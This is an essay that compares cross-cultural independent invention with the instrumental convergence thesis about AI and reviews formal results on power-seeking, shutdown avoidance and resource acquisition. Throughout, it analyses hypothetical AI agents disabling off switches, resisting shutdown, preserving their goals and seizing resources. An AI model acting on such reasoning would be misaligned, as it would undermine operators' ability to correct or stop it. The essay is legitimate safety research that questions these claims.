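Archaeologists working at Kalambo Falls in Zambia found two logs that someone had joined by cutting a notch in one of them. The structure is at least 476,000 years old, much older than our species. It shows that some early humans could build with timber, but it may have been a platform or a walkway rather than the base of a dwelling. Claims of huts from roughly the same period are controversial. The brushwood huts at Ohalo II in Israel are widely accepted, but they are only about 23,000 years old.

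Shelter building may be even older, because chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans all build nests of branches or other plants to sleep in, and our common ancestor with them probably did too. Young apes practise for years and seem to learn some of the skill from their mothers, so nest building isn't purely instinctive. But an innate tendency is harder to rule out for shelter than for rope or containers, which apes don't regularly make.

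Some types of shelter, however, were invented after people left tropical Africa. Examples include the snow house and the mammoth-bone houses that people built on the treeless plains of Ice Age Ukraine. In both cases, people were solving an old problem in a new environment, and the available materials limited what they could build. But these examples don't help much in showing independent invention, since a type of house found in only one region can't show that several regions invented the same thing.

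Common descent best explains shelter in general. If people already built shelters before they dispersed, they would have needed to adapt the practice as they travelled, but not to invent it from nothing.

### Stone flaking without a teacher

Because archaeologists can't observe how the oldest tools were invented, some have tested what people can invent today. Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022), in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, studied knapping, the striking of sharp flakes from stone. The best-known early knapping tradition, the Oldowan, began about 2.6 million years ago. Other researchers had found that students learn to knap better with demonstrations or teaching, and had inferred that early toolmakers must have copied the technique, but these findings show only that teaching helps, not that it is necessary.

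Snyder and colleagues tested 28 adults in south-western Germany, each alone, in four-hour sessions. The task was to get a reward out of a box whose door was tied shut with a rope. Each participant had a painted glass hemisphere, a river cobble and a large granite block. The experimenters never mentioned cutting, and they asked what people knew about stone tools only afterwards, so that the questions wouldn't give them ideas. Twenty-five participants had never seen anyone knap, and two of these had never heard of stone tools.

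All 25 participants tried at least one knapping technique, and 22 made and used a cutting tool without help. Between them they found all four techniques that archaeologists have proposed for early toolmakers. They held the glass in one hand and struck it with the cobble, knocked it against the granite, placed it on a hard surface and hit it from above, or threw it. The two people who had known nothing about stone tools made their first cutting tools after 21 and 23 minutes.

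Most participants didn't see the solution at once. They made an average of about 18 attempts by other means, such as hitting the rope or untwisting it with their fingers, before they first broke off a usable piece. Their flakes also differed slightly from Oldowan ones, as beginners' flakes generally do. The experiment shows that people can discover the basic technique quickly, but not that they can become experts on their own.

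Because the participants worked alone, none of them could copy another. But they had all grown up in a culture with knives, scissors and broken glass, and knew that sharp edges cut. Of the 25, 22 had seen a stone tool, if only in a museum or a picture. The experimenters also supplied a rope that needed cutting and a material that breaks easily into sharp pieces, whereas an early human would have had to notice the problem and find the right stone.

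A later experiment raises the same objection. *Stone tool shaping without direct cultural transmission* (Ferar, Moos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could work out how to shape a handaxe, a large tool that appears in Africa between 1.9 and 1.6 million years ago. Two people with no experience of knapping saw a smooth model of the finished shape and told an expert which flakes to remove, one at a time. Three archaeologists classified the five results. All three accepted one as a handaxe, and one of them accepted another.

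The participants had worked out a sequence of steps that many archaeologists believed people had to copy. But they didn't have to think of the shape or learn to strike the stone, and the expert knew that the target was a handaxe. Ferar and colleagues add that modern adults bring years of cultural learning to the test, which may have helped them indirectly. They suggest repeating the test with young children from different parts of the world.

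Earlier experiments with apes partly answer the objection. Untrained orangutans struck stone against a hard surface and produced sharp pieces, although chimpanzees in a similar test did not. An animal that has never used scissors therefore seems able to discover at least one simple technique.

Snyder and colleagues also propose a history that falls between invention and copying. Early humans may have learned from one another where to find good stone and what was worth cutting, while each worked out how to strike the stone. The group's habits would have made the discovery more likely without passing on the technique, so people would have invented stone flaking again and again. This is possible, but the experiment can't show that it happened.

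### Farming and other late inventions

Rope, bags and shelter may well have spread with the earliest humans, as Brown thinks the use of fire did. He counts fire making as only a near universal because, according to reliable reports, a handful of peoples used fire without being able to light it themselves. They could keep a fire going or get a flame from neighbours. A society can therefore keep using even something as useful as fire without having invented a way to make it.

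Practices that began after people had spread around the world are clearer examples of independent invention. Farming is probably the best. People in the Near East were growing wheat and barley by about 10,500 years ago. Farmers domesticated rice and millet in China, squash and maize in Mexico, and potatoes and quinoa in the Andes. People in the highlands of New Guinea were growing bananas and taro by about 7,000 years ago.

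Maize descends from teosinte, a wild grass of Mexico, and wheat descends from wild grasses of the Near East. The idea of planting could still have spread from one region to the other and been applied to a local plant. But the ancestors of the first Mexican farmers had left Asia before farming existed there, and there is no sign of later contact that could have brought the idea. Independent invention is the remaining explanation, since neither common descent nor diffusion accounts for farming in both places.

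Even so, the inventors had all inherited a knowledge of plants and probably ways of making string and baskets. The climate had also become warmer and more stable after the last Ice Age, which may explain why farming began in several regions within a few thousand years. But the climate was a shared condition, not a shared source of the technique, so if anything it fits the idea that similar conditions led people to similar solutions.

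Neither farming nor pottery is found in every society. Many peoples lived by hunting and gathering until recent times. The Polynesians' ancestors made pots, but later generations gave them up and used wooden bowls, gourds and coconut shells. So the practices with the best evidence of independent invention are not universal, and universal practices are often so old that people may have inherited them.

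This is partly because an early invention has had more time to reach everyone, and people could take it with them when they dispersed. A late one has to spread between established societies or arise separately in each. The second premise of the argument, as a claim about universals, therefore remains unproved for rope, containers and shelter. A weaker version is well supported, namely that people on different continents independently invented some of the same useful practices.

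## What counts as a common problem and as the same solution

The people who invented farming and pottery on different continents may have done so independently, but they had the same bodily needs, whereas a paperclip-making AI and a diamond-making AI have no final goal in common. The inventions may therefore show only that creatures who want the same things tend to get them in similar ways, which is much less surprising than instrumental convergence.

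### Shared needs and different goals

Malinowski, Smith's opponent in the argument about matches, later tried to explain culture by what human bodies require. In *A Scientific Theory of Culture and Other Essays* (1961, first published in 1944), he argued that people everywhere, "arctic or tropic, desert or steppe", must stay within a certain range of temperature and have air, food and water. Every culture has to meet these inborn needs, but the ways of meeting them are not inborn. Malinowski points out that people already have houses and clothes when a squall arrives or the temperature falls, so they don't search haphazardly for shelter or snatch up a fur. They also have customs about who makes houses and clothes and who may use them.

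When people say that AI agents would converge without a shared objective, they may mean that the agents have no built-in disposition towards the same means, or that they have no final goal in common. Anthropology gives some support to the idea that people can act alike without a built-in disposition, since they can build houses without an instinct for building. But anthropologists mostly assume that people want the same ends, such as being warm. Goldenweiser's example of rules against killing certain animals is an exception, because people adopted the rules for unrelated reasons, but he offered no verified histories.

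The gap is a little narrower than it looks, because a need is not quite the same as a want. Malinowski defined biological needs for the community as a whole, which needs enough births to keep up its numbers even if some members want no children. AI agents have needs in this sense too, since they can't run without electricity and working hardware, whatever their goals. Similar machines can therefore give agents a common practical problem, somewhat as similar bodies do for humans. But the motive for solving it differs. A thirsty person wants water even with no plans for tomorrow, whereas an agent with no inborn concern for itself has a reason to secure its electricity only if it still has something to do.

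It isn't always clear that AI agents have different final goals, either. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes systems in which a user states an objective in ordinary language, a language model develops a plan and the system carries it out. If one such agent has to book a flight and another has to repair a program, both may ultimately be trying to do what the user asked. They would then share a final goal, and we could explain their similar behaviour in the same way as we explain why all peoples look for water. Giving agents different tasks is therefore not enough to show that agents with different final goals converge.

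### Rope and the waterskin

The human cases would be more relevant if people wanted some of the same tools even when their needs differed. Rope may be such a tool, since people use it to bind, haul, climb and fish.

Four imaginary peoples have less in common than any real ones. The cliff people live on birds' eggs and spend their days climbing. The mist people absorb all the water they need through their skin and care mostly about raising large stones. The lake people catch fish in nets and drink from the lake. The desert people travel for days between wells with loads tied to their animals. Only the desert people have much use for a waterskin, but all four want rope. An explorer who found waterskins in all four places could reasonably guess that everyone there needed to carry something to drink, but could infer much less about what they wanted if the only thing all four had was rope.

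Rope is widely useful because it transmits a pull, and many tasks involve pulling something or holding it in place. A waterskin has fewer uses because its function, carrying liquid, is much closer to a particular goal. As a rough rule, the more steps between a tool and the final goal, the more goals the tool can serve.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that each people has m tasks, drawn independently from all the tasks that a people might have, and that a tool would help with a fraction p of those possible tasks. The probability that a people has at least one use for the tool is:

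P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If rope helps with one task in five and a waterskin with one in fifty, a people with ten tasks has about an 89 per cent chance of having a use for rope and an 18 per cent chance of having a use for a waterskin. For a people with only one task, the chances are 20 and 2 per cent. The fractions are invented, but they show that most peoples can want a tool that is useless for most tasks. This depends on how many tasks each people has, and a single final goal can involve a great many. A machine whose only goal is to build the world's largest telescope still has to dig, lift, fasten, measure and pay its suppliers.

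This repair mostly succeeds because it shows how a common problem could arise without a common final goal. The four peoples still live in the same physical world and have bodies that can use rope, but AI agents also share a physical world, and many run on similar computers.

But a tool that is useful to everyone need not be the best choice for anyone. Rope is useful to all four peoples, but none of them needs it, because the cliff people could cut steps, the mist people could build ramps, the lake people could use spears and the desert people could pack their loads in baskets. The desert people can hardly do without some kind of water container, but the other three peoples can. The number of goals a means serves is therefore separate from the number of alternatives to it. Instrumental convergence requires means that serve many goals and have few good alternatives.

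Malinowski's theory includes an example of different ends leading to similar means. He noticed that people who organize to get food, raise children or defend themselves all have to produce and maintain equipment, train newcomers, enforce rules and give someone authority. He called these the four "instrumental needs". A bank exists to supply credit and handle investments, but it also trains apprentices and has by-laws. An army and a tribal council do different things, but both have to feed and house their members. He describes the behaviour that culture requires as no less "stringent and ineluctable" than the demands of the body, in a passage quoted in the web article *Malinowski’s “new science” of culture (part 2)*.

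These cases are closer to instrumental convergence than pots are, because banks and armies have different purposes. However, Malinowski thought some of these needs followed from his diagram of an institution, which already included personnel, rules and equipment. If a group without rules doesn't count as an institution, then all institutions have rules by definition. The same difficulty arises with power. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's remark that power is extremely useful for accomplishing objectives, "indeed, it is so almost by definition". If power just means the ability to achieve one's goals, we can't tell from its usefulness which things an agent will try to get.

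### Staying in operation and having resources

Rope helps with some tasks, but staying in operation is in one respect even more widely useful, because an agent that is off can't do anything. Tarsney gives the familiar example that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

If an agent is shut down before it fetches the coffee, though, someone else may still fetch it. Malinowski's institutions last for generations because they keep replacing their members, so a bank can stay open without any particular clerk. An AI agent is in much the same position as the clerk if another system can finish its work, which is why Bostrom made an exception for software that can copy itself. Fetching coffee also takes the agent only a few minutes. Agents with very different goals share a reason to stay in operation until their work is finished or another system can be relied on to finish it. That resembles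 the shared reason for having rope, but many agents would need to stay in operation only briefly.

Resources are harder to classify because the word covers so many things. Energy and computing time are useful for many tasks, and money may be even more versatile, but only where people will accept it. A particular ore has fewer uses. An agent whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible always has a use for more steel, but one whose goal is to make a single cup of coffee has little use for a second kettle. It is therefore much safer to claim that agents with different goals will need some energy than to claim that they will seek as much as they can get.

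Goal preservation is more controversial. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the usual argument that an agent has reason to protect its goals because it would stop working toward them if they changed. It argues that an agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This seems right about the agent after the change. But a paperclip maker that sees the change coming still wants paperclips when it decides whether to allow it, so preventing the change looks like an ordinary means to more paperclips.

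Even if the usual argument survives, each means on Bostrom's list needs its own test, just as rope and waterskins do, because an argument for one convergent goal doesn't automatically support the others. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who examines what agents with randomly selected desires would have reason to do, describes instrumental convergence as the thesis that "a wide range of ends have common means". According to Tarsney, Gallow concludes that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't think that power-seeking is among them.

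### How finely to describe a solution

The anthropologist Herbert Spinden, who took Malinowski's side against Smith in *Culture*, wrote that separate societies can solve "about the same problems of life in about the same way". The word "about" leaves open how similar the problems and solutions must be. Every people has some form of shelter, but very few build igloos. Whether Arctic hunters and desert nomads have found the same solution depends on the level of description, or how finely we describe what they do.

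Malinowski's own example in the same book is paper. People made it from papyrus in Egypt, rags in China and another material in Mexico, so in his words it is "identical only in its function". He took this as evidence of independent invention, because each people had to work out its own technique. That is reasonable, but the three products may also be different inventions that share a name.

Agreement is easier to find under a coarse description, and it becomes trivial if the description is coarse enough. If "shelter" meant anything that stops people from dying of cold, then every people that survived a cold winter would have shelter by definition. Under the narrower, ordinary meaning, the claim that all peoples have shelters is informative because it could have been false. Malinowski lists clothing, fire and enclosed spaces as ways of keeping warm, so a people could conceivably have relied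 on furs and fires and never built anything.

The number of good solutions also depends on how we count them. Malinowski's list gives three ways of keeping warm, but there are thousands of designs for a house. Someone who says that a practical problem has few good solutions must therefore say what counts as one solution, preferably before looking at what people or agents do. The table compares descriptions of the two cases at three levels.

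| Level of description | Cold weather | Possible shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | Keep from freezing | Get the task done despite a possible shutdown |
| Kinds of solution | Wear clothing, light a fire, build a shelter | Prevent the shutdown, finish sooner, hand over the work |
| Particular solutions | Build a house of snow | Disable the off switch, ask the operator for another hour |

Evidence for a coarse description doesn't support a claim about a fine one. Every people has to deal with the weather, but not every people builds igloos. Likewise, even if every agent with a long task has to deal with the possibility of shutdown, it doesn't follow that every such agent will disable its off switch.

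Counting different solutions as the same is a more serious mistake for AI than for anthropology. An anthropologist who wants to know whether people everywhere build shelters can usually ignore the difference between a hut and a tent. But an AI agent could try to prevent a shutdown by asking for another hour or by disabling its off switch, and someone worried about its safety mainly wants to know which it will choose.

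### Which kind of universal?

In an essay in Dædalus, Brown distinguishes five kinds of universal, which help show that "agents will tend to preserve themselves" could be any of several different claims.

An absolute universal has no known exceptions. Self-preservation can't be an absolute universal among all possible agents, because we can imagine an agent whose final goal is to be switched off. It could still be universal among the agents that people build. Brown's claims concern a limited set of known societies, whereas the convergence thesis concerns possible goals, of which there are far too many to list. To say that something is useful for "most" of them, we need a way of weighing them, which formal definitions of convergence are meant to provide.

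Near universals have a few known or suspected exceptions. Keeping domestic dogs is a near universal, since reliable reports describe a very few peoples who had none. Under Arbital's threshold of 90 per cent of goals, a convergent strategy is roughly a near universal too. But the exceptions may matter more than their rarity suggests, because agents that are indifferent to shutdown, though rare among possible goals, could become common in practice if people deliberately build many of them.

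Conditional universals seem to suit self-preservation best. The claim would be that an agent will try to stay on if its goal is unfinished, nobody else is likely to finish it, and staying on requires it to give up little that it cares about. As with calluses, the rule would be universal even if many agents never met the conditions. But we might keep adding conditions until the rule means only that agents stay on whenever that is the best thing for them to do. To avoid this, we must be able to check the conditions without first seeing what the agent does.

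For resource acquisition, the better model is probably a statistical universal, which occurs in unrelated societies more often than we would expect by chance. Brown's example is the word for the pupil of the eye. Unrelated languages often name the pupil after the same thing, which is striking because they could have named it after so many others. A similar claim about AI would need a comparison with how often agents gather computing time when it is useless to them. If they gather it at least as often then as when it would help them, the behavior is not evidence of convergence.

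Brown's remaining category is the universal pool, a limited set of options from which each society selects. Languages, for example, draw their sounds from a finite set of possible ones. An early twentieth-century study found that a small number of contrasts, such as sex and generation, accounted for nearly all the differences between systems of kinship terms. Boas's four forms of marriage are a similar pool. If AI agents dealt with possible shutdown in only a handful of ways, those ways would be a universal pool, even if no single way was common to most agents. Limited possibilities alone can explain this kind of universal better than they can explain the others.

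Brown also separates what people do from what they have a concept of. Every people's language has grammar, but not every people has the concept of grammar. He calls grammar an "etic" fact about all peoples and an "emic" fact only about those that have the concept. Similarly, an AI agent might behave in ways that keep it running without representing this as a goal. For example, it might avoid a command only because it crashed the agent's program during training. An observer could call this self-preservation, but it would not be an instrumental goal. Thorstad notes that many arguments for convergence assume that we can accurately model AI agents as having goals and optimizing for them. A pattern in their behaviour doesn't establish this by itself.

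### Is the thesis too vague to predict anything?

With so many possible readings, almost any behaviour might count as support for instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in October, Arepo (2026) argues that the concept's definition is so murky that it may never have made meaningful predictions about the real world, and suspects that nobody can repair it. Arepo also places the concept among sweeping predictions made before there was evidence, which have rarely come true. On the best interpretation Arepo can find, the concept does make predictions, but it is much worse than a good general model of AI behaviour should be.

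Arepo disclaims expertise in the field and calls the essay a work in progress, but the complaint about definitions has some force. Bostrom refers to a "wide range" of goals and to "many" agents without specifying how wide or how many. Writers also disagree about what the thesis includes. Gallow claims only that many ends have common means, while Arepo's summary of the thesis adds that the best outcomes for arbitrary agents are unlikely to leave humans in control. One can accept Gallow's version and reject this addition, so evidence against an AI takeover is not necessarily evidence against common means.

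Describing behaviour too broadly makes the problem worse. Suppose an agent resists shutdown, and someone calls this self-preservation. Another agent accepts shutdown, and the same person says it is preserving its operators' trust so that they will run it again. If both results count as confirmation, the thesis has predicted nothing. This is a fair objection to careless use of the thesis, but it doesn't show that the thesis is incoherent, because we can decide in advance which behaviour would count against it.

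Malinowski faced a similar complaint about his definitions of institutions. He defined the family as the institution that turns newborn humans into full citizens, and he thought this was true of every human society. He admitted that such definitions might seem "vague, insipid, and useless", but replied that anthropologists could use them to work out what to look for. For instance, if a local community is a group of neighbours who jointly control, use and defend a territory, a fieldworker should find out where its boundaries are, who holds the land and how people get their food.

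A coarse pattern can be useful for forecasting. Someone who knew only that a group was about to settle in the Arctic could predict that the settlers would put a lot of effort into keeping warm. The prediction wouldn't mention igloos, but it would be informative, because we wouldn't expect the same effort from settlers on a tropical island. Similarly, we might predict that an agent with a month-long task will deal with interruptions, limits on computing time and missing permissions, even if we don't know what the task is. This forecasts which problems the agent will try to solve, and people who test AI agents can use it to decide where to look.

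The prediction can also fail. Suppose researchers offer agents extra running time in exchange for a small reduction in the score they are trying to maximize. The agents have widely varying tasks, which only some have finished. If those with unfinished tasks are no more willing to accept the trade than the rest, that counts against the prediction. If they are more willing, the result supports the prediction but doesn't show whether they would lie to their operators to get the time.

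Even a well-defined thesis about convergent goals may leave many of an agent's choices unpredicted. Tarsney argues that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. For example, if a castaway can take either a rope or an axe from a wreck, the rope gives more power to someone who wants to climb, and the axe to someone who wants to cut wood. We can't predict the choice until we know what the castaway is trying to do.

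If the castaway could instead take everything on the ship, and taking the extra things had no downside, we could predict the choice quite confidently. Tarsney thinks that convergence is likewise more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Such an agent could achieve almost any outcome it wanted, so we would need to know much less about its final goal to see why it might take the opportunity. We would need to know more about that goal to predict whether an agent would choose more computing time or better data, just as we would for a castaway choosing between the rope and the axe.

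## When different goals favour the same action

The castaway's choice between the rope and the axe would be easier to predict if one led to a single outcome and the other left many open, because more of the castaway's possible goals would then favour the one that left many open. Much of the mathematics of instrumental convergence makes this idea precise, and this mathematics is the main formal support for the premise that AI agents with different final goals face common practical problems.

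### One outcome against three

Suppose an operator is about to switch off an agent. The agent can let this happen, or it can stay on and do one of three things: make paperclips, make diamonds or map the seabed. We know nothing about its goals, so we draw a value for each of the four outcomes, independently and from the same continuous distribution, which makes ties practically impossible. Every outcome then has the same chance of being the most valuable. Being off is best with probability 1/4, and staying on is best with probability 3/4. If staying on leads to n outcomes instead of three, the probability that it is best is:

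P = n / (n + 1)

If staying on leaves 99 outcomes open, the probability that the agent stays on is 99/100. Each of those outcomes has a probability of 1/100, the same as being off, so we can predict that the agent will stay on but not what it will do afterwards.

The result also depends on how goals are spread among agents. Suppose designers build half of all agents to value being off above everything else, and the other half still have random goals. The probability that staying on is best falls to 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Giving the agents more possible outcomes raises this probability, but never above 1/2, and even with 99 outcomes it is just under that limit.

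Now suppose that all agents want the same thing most, such as to record the temperature at noon tomorrow, and can do it only while they are on. The probability that staying on is best rises to 1. It isn't surprising that these agents act alike, because they share a need, like thirsty people looking for water. The agents with random goals share only the options open to them, and three of the four things they might want require staying on.

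We can tell the two cases apart by taking options away. If the agents can only make paperclips or be off, half of those with random goals will stay on, but all of those that want to record the temperature will stay on as long as they can still record it.

A probability of 1 doesn't always mean that agents share a need, though. Suppose designers built some agents to want paperclips most, others diamonds and the rest a map of the seabed. All of them would stay on, for three different reasons. This is closer to the convergence thesis, but it follows from the designers' choice of goals, not from the number of outcomes.

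### Counting reward functions

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, a standard model of choice over time. Each has a set of states, a set of actions and a rule that gives the probability of reaching each state after each action. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the largest total reward. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards in the total.

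They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, they take the largest total reward that an agent could collect from there, V*(s, γ), and average it over many reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E stands for the average. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the four-outcome example, with rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. Being on, with the choice still to make, has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

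High power alone doesn't show that agents will choose an option, so Turner and colleagues also use an argument from symmetry. If a reward function makes being off best, swapping its rewards for being off and for making paperclips produces a function that makes paperclips best, so the agent should stay on. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so each function that favours being off has its own partner that favours staying on. The functions that favour diamonds or maps also favour staying on, and they aren't among these partners. The same argument works in larger environments if the possibilities that one action opens up contain a copy of those that another opens up.

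There are infinitely many reward functions, so it isn't obvious what "most" of them means. Turner and colleagues take one reward function at a time and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. One action is optimal for most reward functions, compared with another, if it is optimal in at least as many of these rearrangements as the other, whichever reward function we start from. For example, four different rewards can be arranged in 24 ways. Being off has the highest reward in six of these, and staying on is optimal in the other 18. This agrees with the earlier figure of 3/4, without assuming a particular distribution of values.

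However, this count gives every arrangement equal weight, whether or not anybody would build an agent with those rewards. If designers build half of all agents to value being off most and the rest have random goals, 18 of the 24 arrangements still favour staying on, but five agents in eight would accept being switched off (the half built that way and a quarter of the others). A result that holds for most reward functions therefore may not hold for most agents. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

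Their clearest result about shutdown concerns agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited time. Such agents tend not to end up in any one particular state if they could stay in others instead. A robot that can idle anywhere in a room will probably not settle on a given spot, although it may cross it. But an agent can't cross a shutdown state, because it can't leave one, so it tends to avoid shutdown. An agent with no patience has less reason to avoid it. If only the next moment counts and staying on leads first to a single intermediate state, the agent chooses between that state and shutdown, and each is equally likely to have the higher reward.

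Optimal agents don't always seek power in this sense. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the route to the lower-power state is best for two thirds of randomly drawn reward functions. Keeping options open can also prevent harm. A robot crossing a room with a vase in it tends not to break the vase straight away, because it can't undo the damage.

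*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that different goals can favour the same action even when the agent isn't optimal. The agent only needs a setting, such as its reward function, that can be changed to redirect it from one outcome to several others. The paper's example is a simplified Pac-Man who can die at once or survive to eat either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign three different values to death, the cherry and the apple, and four of them make survival best. More generally, if each setting that leads to death can be matched with n settings that lead to survival, and no survival setting is matched twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

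This applies to some very simple choosers. One that ignores its goals and picks one of the three outcomes at random will survive two times in three. In the four-outcome example, an agent that chooses at random stays on three times in four, exactly as often as one that carefully pursues a randomly drawn goal. To tell whether agents stay on in order to achieve something, we would therefore have to change their goals and see whether their choices change too. The theorem doesn't apply to the "stubborn" chooser that Turner and Tadepalli also describe, because it picks death whatever its settings.

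### Taking resources from a region

Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model resources directly. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, and the agent divides its resources among them at each step. Actions can use up or produce resources. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and chooses the plan with the highest total.

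Suppose the agent doesn't care about a region but can extract resources there with no lasting loss, as when solar panels eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan extracts something from the region.

The agent may even care about the region to some extent. Let u be the best result it can achieve elsewhere without the region's resources and v a result it can achieve with them. Let Δ be the largest difference that the state of the region could make to its total. Every optimal plan takes resources from the region if:

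v > u + Δ

Imagine an agent whose goal is to build a telescope, and suppose it could get energy from a forest. The telescope would be worth 100 to it without that energy and 110 with it. If the state of the forest makes a difference of at most 5 to the agent, it will take some of the energy. If the difference could be 20, the theorem gives no prediction.

The theorem shows only that the agent takes something. To examine how much it takes, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy universe in which every region is a row of zeros and ones. The agent wants ones, though it may value them more in some regions than in others. It can burn a digit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a zero into a one. If it is indifferent to a region, and the other regions contain at least as many zeros as that region has digits, it burns everything there except perhaps a single digit. If it cares about the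 region, it still turns zeros into ones or burns them until at most one zero remains. People living there might object to either outcome.

This agent wants more energy because it always has another zero to change, whereas an agent that wants a single cup of coffee can finish its task. Delay also doesn't matter in the model, since only the final state counts. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for that agent because it would delay the delivery. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also admit that their agent is more or less omniscient and stands outside its environment, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent.

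Their result describes what an agent will do if it cares little enough about a region, and it needs no assumption about how goals are spread among agents. We therefore can't use it to work out how many agents will take resources until we know how many are that indifferent.

### Weak, strict and absolute convergence

Tarsney asks what can be shown with weaker assumptions about the agent's environment and goals. His agents make a series of choices, some followed by chance events, until they reach a final outcome. At each point, an agent can bring about any of a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. It chooses the one with the highest expected utility.

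Tarsney defines a "random agent" by three conditions. First, any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of those values among the outcomes. Second, no utility function is ruled out in advance. Third, the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all the outcomes, because an indifferent agent would have no goals. He doesn't assume that the values are independent of one another.

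Suppose a random agent chooses between two options, one of which serves a given goal better. The goal is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose that option as the other, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Whether power is convergent, and how strongly, depends on how we define having more power.

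| What the more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|
| All the lotteries that the other position offers, and more | Strict |
| All of them, with room to shift the probabilities in every direction | Absolute |
| All of them after some relabelling of the outcomes, and more | Weak |
| All of them after relabelling, with room in every direction | Strict |

The four-outcome example belongs in the third row. The agent can't bring about "off" by staying on, but it could if we swapped the labels "off" and "paperclips". The general result therefore guarantees only that staying on is at least as likely as being off. The 3/4 figure comes from additional assumptions about how we draw the values. Extra lotteries don't always make agents more likely to choose the more powerful position, because they may appeal only to agents that would have chosen it anyway.

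If the agent can stay on now and still switch itself off later, the example moves to the first row. The three quarters of agents that value paperclips, diamonds or maps most will stay on. The remaining quarter can get what they want either way. If they choose at random, half of them will stay on too, which raises the share that stays on to 7/8. Tarsney defends the usefulness of survival in a similar way. With some idealization, an agent that survives can do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed.

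If one position is more powerful than another in the absolute sense, every agent that isn't wholly indifferent will also accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Tarsney thinks this is a reason to take even his elementary results seriously. But he concedes that a real option rarely includes everything its alternatives offer, since most choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

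He also proves that no ranking of every possible position can represent a convergent goal. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the other three. A second option lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the others should take the first option, which guarantees success, because the second gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. So even if the outcome an agent singles out is entirely random, we can't say which option gives more useful power until we know whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please.

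Tarsney therefore concludes that convergence may have limited predictive value, except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. He offers no argument that the final goals of real AI agents will be close to random.

### A bias is not a guarantee

Gallow's imaginary superintelligence, Sia, has random desires in a somewhat different sense. We expect her to value each possible world equally, she is as likely to value a world more than we expect as less, and we can't infer how much she values one world from how much she values another. From these assumptions, Gallow proves that for any two courses of action, she is as likely to prefer one as the other.

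This is consistent with the figure of 3/4. Being off has an even chance of beating each of paperclips, diamonds and a map, but only a 1/4 chance of beating all three. Staying on is therefore favoured as a group of plans, although no single plan in the group is favoured over being off. If taking over the world is one of many things an agent could do after staying on, the argument gives no particular reason to expect it.

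Gallow does find three biases. One is towards choices that leave Sia more choices later, for essentially this reason. Another is towards keeping her present desires, at least in many simple cases. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them and certainly take the first prize. She may also care about the change itself, so she has three possible results to compare, and she keeps her desires in two of them. If the values of all three come from the same distribution, she will keep her desires with probability 2/3.

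The third bias is towards choices that leave less to chance. The expected value of an act with many possible results averages over all of them, so such an act is less often the best or the worst available. In an example with three acts that leave different amounts to chance, the probabilities of being chosen are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, from the act that leaves least to chance to the one that leaves most.

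None of these biases is quite the same as seeking survival or resources. Gallow imagines Sia choosing between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that, if she survives, returns her to the same choice. Playing gives her more later choices, so random desires can favour it despite the 1 in 6 chance of death. She might also avoid improving her own mind because she couldn't foresee what she would choose afterwards.

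Tarsney, by contrast, counts better information as a convergent goal because an agent can always ignore what it learns. The disagreement comes mostly from what the agents can care about. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes and give up nothing to get the information, so it can't hurt them. Sia may also care about how she gets to an outcome, and may even want not to know something. Allowing such desires seems realistic for an agent that could want anything, but it makes nearly every means less dependable.

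Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very few will say either. Even if Sia is somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, she may still be very unlikely to do it. Tarsney replies that a prediction doesn't have to be nearly certain to matter. He thinks a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. That is a good reason for caution, but the biases Gallow identifies don't show that the chance is anywhere near 50 per cent.

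In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said that critics should object to his probability distribution over desires, and asked which one they would use instead. His assumption that an agent values each outcome independently is doubtful, because agents usually value similar outcomes similarly. If an agent sees no difference between paperclips, diamonds and maps, those three outcomes count as one, and the probability that staying on is best falls from 3/4 to 1/2. But similarity can also raise that probability. If being off is much like any other situation in which nothing gets made, an agent that wants things made will rarely rank it highest.

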